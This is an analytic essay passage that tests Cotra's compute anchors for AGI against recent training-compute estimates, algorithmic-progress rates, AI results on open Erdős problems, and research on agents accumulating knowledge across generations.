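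Developers have probably passed 5e26 FLOP without announcing it. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, infers from the available hardware that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3e27 FLOP to train. If the model uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token, as the post assumes, and training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, it would have trained on about 1.7e14 tokens.

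By Cotra's measure of reading speed, that is more than 50,000 lifetimes of reading, but the computation is only 1,300 lifetimes' worth. The numbers differ because the model would use about one-fortieth as much computation on each token as a brain performs while reading it. If the inference is right, developers have compensated for this lower computation per word by training the model on far more text than a person could read.

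Some public estimates of compute can't be used to test the anchors. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method assumes a relationship between compute and ability, which a test of the anchors would have to check.

### Converting to 2020 algorithms

Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, and a FLOP spent in 2025 achieved more than one spent in 2020. If algorithms become more efficient by the same factor every year, the conversion for Grok 4 is

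2020-equivalent compute = 5e26 FLOP × (yearly gain)^5

Nobody knows the yearly gain well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all of about three or four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four to eight times a year from two generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with error ranges from one to ten.

| Assumed gain in efficiency since 2020 | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent FLOP | Compared with Cotra's medians |
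|---|---|---|
| None | 5e26 | Half the lifetime hypothesis's 1e27 |
| Tenfold in total | 5e27 | 5 times the lifetime median |
| 3 times a year | 1e29 | 100 times the lifetime median, but 80 times below the short-horizon hypothesis's 1e31 |
| 6 times a year | 4e30 | 4,000 times the lifetime median, and less than 3 times below the short-horizon one |
| 60 times a year | 4e35 | Above 3e34, the median of her whole model in simplified form |

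The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That is probably the wrong rate for this purpose. A developer can match an old model with little compute by training a small one on a stronger model's output, but this doesn't help build the strongest model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves such distilled models out of its data.

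The tenfold row is a pessimistic reading of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. For models trained with only 1e16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from better hardware. For large models, the paper accounts for a factor of about 3,360. Most of that came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which GPT-3 already used in 2020. The other gains the paper identifies are a factor of 3.7 from balancing model size against data and 2.6 from smaller improvements, which multiply to about ten.

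The tenfold figure is probably too low because the paper covers only pretraining, which also helps explain why other estimates are so much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be better data. If so, part of the multiplier in the table would come from text that a 2020 algorithm could also have used.

### What the comparison can test

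Any rate from three to six times a year puts Grok 4 well above even the lifetime hypothesis's adjusted median of 1e28. Models stronger than Grok 4 still fall short of ordinary employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had the highest overall scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

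This is good evidence that a thousand lifetimes of computation isn't enough with the methods developers use now. It doesn't rule out the upper tail of Cotra's lifetime distribution, and it is very weak evidence against Byrnes's version of the hypothesis. He expects 1e24 FLOP or less to be enough for a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, so failures with other algorithms can't refute his claim.

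The short-horizon hypothesis is closer to being tested. If six years of progress multiply the supposed 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5 by three each year, the result is about 9e29 FLOP; if they multiply it by six each year, the result is about 6e31. Developers may therefore have passed the short-horizon median in 2026, or may still be a factor of ten short of it.

Training runs provide very little evidence about the evolution anchor. Even 4e30 FLOP is more than ten orders of magnitude below the anchor's 1e41, so a disappointing model at that scale wouldn't show that AGI needs evolution's total. An impressive model would suggest that the total is too high, but not that culture is the reason. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to train a second model with the same amount of computation but nothing that people had written or made. AlphaGo Zero was such an experiment for Go. No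 comparable experiment exists for general ability, and it isn't clear what the second model would train on.

### Why broad knowledge might not be enough

Several explanations fit the combination of broad competence and limited effects, and they have different implications for the anchors.

The simplest explanation is that neural networks learn less from each example than people do. On this view, the lifetime anchor is a fair measure of what an efficient learner needs, and developers need more compute because their networks learn inefficiently. The 50,000 lifetimes of reading support this view. But a model that goes through all that text once also learns medicine, law and several dozen languages, which no child does, so the comparison overstates how inefficiently it learns any single skill.

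Models may also lack skills that take a long time to practice, such as running a project for months. This is the problem Cotra's horizon length is meant to capture. If it's the main problem, the lifetime figure is too low for a reason unrelated to culture, since a child raised on the same books also gets years of feedback from acting in the world.

The explanation most relevant to culture is that the written record contains answers but not the process that produced them, so a model could learn most of what people know and still be unable to add to it. For AGI that has to make discoveries, using the record would then save developers much less computation than it appears to, because they would have to find another way to teach discovery.

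If the last explanation is right, models trained on text should do well on questions with known answers and fail on important questions that nobody has answered.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to check this, because an open problem has no solution for a model to have memorized. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and in July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that he said Claude Fable 5 had found. But companies announce successes and rarely report how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much a mathematician helped.

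Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom maintains a catalog of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were then unsolved. He picked the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult, including only those whose solution a person could publish in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no human help.

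OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
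| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. For 56 of the other problems, between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, produced nothing.

Problem 1 illustrates the difficulty. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was only about 22 percent of 2^n. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

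Astra's success on problem 1 contradicts the strong version of the explanation, that models can only repeat known answers, because there was no existing proof or disproof to copy. A weaker version, that models rarely go beyond known answers, fits the results better, since the success rate was 3 percent and only the newest of five models succeeded. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

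The 3 percent is hard to interpret on its own, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The OpenAI model's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. In some of its failures, Astra may have had correct ideas that it couldn't formalize within the budget.

Later results suggest that the benchmark did understate what AI can do. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the project's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, all within less than three months. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 of 68 isn't a success rate for AI, because the page also counts solutions found without AI and doesn't give the number of problems OpenAI tried and failed to solve.

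It is less clear how much of this counts as discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that experts may need a long time to judge which ideas are really new. People also build on existing ideas by combining them, as Boyd and colleagues observed of toolmakers, so recombination alone isn't a reason to dismiss the results. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark supplied the questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt writes that in his own work, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

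The runs are also relevant to the long-horizon explanation. Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours of working time, so it can pursue a difficult goal by itself for several days. But Lean reports an error as soon as a step fails. Work on a new drug or a new company has no such checker, so Astra's success in mathematics doesn't show that it could do that work.

The Erdős agents had an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, giving the agents this collection made no difference to their accuracy, which supports Byrnes's point that a library is not much use to someone who hasn't learned the subject. The agents may already have learned what they needed from such papers in training, or they may have been unable to identify which papers would help.

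### What reinforcement learning adds

Astra's results can't all be credited to text, because developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, from which a model can learn things no one wrote down. The compute figure for such a model therefore includes some of the compute needed for discovery, as well as the compute needed to learn what others have found.

Reinforcement learning has made total training compute a worse guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. It did better largely because OpenAI put more work into the stages after pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 wasn't judged much better than smaller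 models like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. If the lifetime anchor measured the main obstacle, the model with the most compute should have stood out more.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training by giving both versions many tries at each problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given enough tries. This suggests that the original models could already reach the solutions and that training made those solutions easier to find.

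Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL*, where they trained for much longer on a wider variety of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the original model couldn't solve in any number of tries. The two results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing abilities and long training adds to them. Both studies used models far smaller than Astra, and the Erdős runs don't distinguish what Astra learned by reading from what it learned by practice.

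If the first result holds for the largest models, the written record contributes more than it seems to, because even abilities that appear during reinforcement learning come from text. If the second result holds, developers have begun to use their own compute for discovery, and the amount could grow a great deal before it came close to the 1e35 FLOP that human brains have performed.

### Cultural technology or individual mind

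Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, not an intelligent agent in the making. They group it with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, each of which summarized and reorganized knowledge on a scale no individual could, and changed society without having a mind. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat a language model as something like a person who has read a lot, as all these comparisons do.

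If they are right, neither anchor is relevant to language models, because evolution and childhood produced minds, whereas a language model is a technology for passing on knowledge, like the printing press. The view also explains why a model with 500 lifetimes of computation can contain so much knowledge and still not do an employee's job, since a library has the same limitation. Gopnik has long contrasted imitation, which such systems do well, with the way children experiment to find out how the world works.

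The Erdős results are hard to reconcile with this position, because a model disproved a 95-year-old conjecture with nobody guiding it, and libraries don't do that. Farrell and colleagues could answer that the model is still part of a human system, since people posed the problem, built the proof checker and now have to make sense of the solution. That's true, but a graduate student depends on other people in the same ways. Reinforcement learning weakens the view further, because it lets a model improve by trying things and seeing what happens, which is similar to how Gopnik says children learn.

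A product of culture can also be an individual learner. According to Heyes, people acquire even some of their ability to learn through culture. The useful part of the argument is its description of pretraining, which does turn other people's work into something a user can draw on, though it fits the models of 2023 much better than those of late 2026.

### Agents that build on one another's work

If AI systems could build up a culture of their own, the computation behind their abilities would look more like a society's than a single learner's.

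Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, showed this on a small scale with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks included remembering a sequence, visiting goals in the right order and finding a short route between several places. Each agent could watch a member of the previous generation for part of the time and had to act alone for the rest. In one version, a generation lasted a few attempts at a task, and agents passed on facts about it. In the other, each generation trained from scratch while watching its predecessors, and passed on skills.

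Later generations did better than earlier ones in both versions. They also beat agents that had the same total experience in a single long lifetime, so the improvement didn't come just from extra practice. For accumulation to happen, agents had to balance watching others with learning on their own. Those that relied too much on watching added nothing new, as in the models of imitation by Boyd and colleagues, and those that never watched had to start over. The tasks were tiny and the experimenters arranged who watched whom, so the results show that accumulation can happen, but not how much compute it would save for AGI.

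Later systems store their discoveries outside the model. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each version. The best versions go into a database, and the models use them as starting points for further changes. The system found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

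In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own software and kept an archive of the versions. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system improved less when run without the archive. The language model never changed, so the gain came entirely from tools and working methods inherited from earlier versions, much as a modern person can do more than an ancestor with a similar brain.

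The Erdős runs are an example of work without accumulation, because Epoch ran each attempt in a sealed container. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, using what look like three different arguments. After the first success, the other five attempts cost several hundred dollars and rediscovered something that a single page of notes could have conveyed.

That will change as the proofs spread. Epoch AI warns that published solutions may enter the training data of later models, which would spoil the benchmark, although no model it had tested by late October had a published training cutoff late enough for this. For compute estimates, this contamination is an example of how culture passes on discoveries. Bloom has already restated Astra's disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural, and a future model can be trained on his version with almost no compute.
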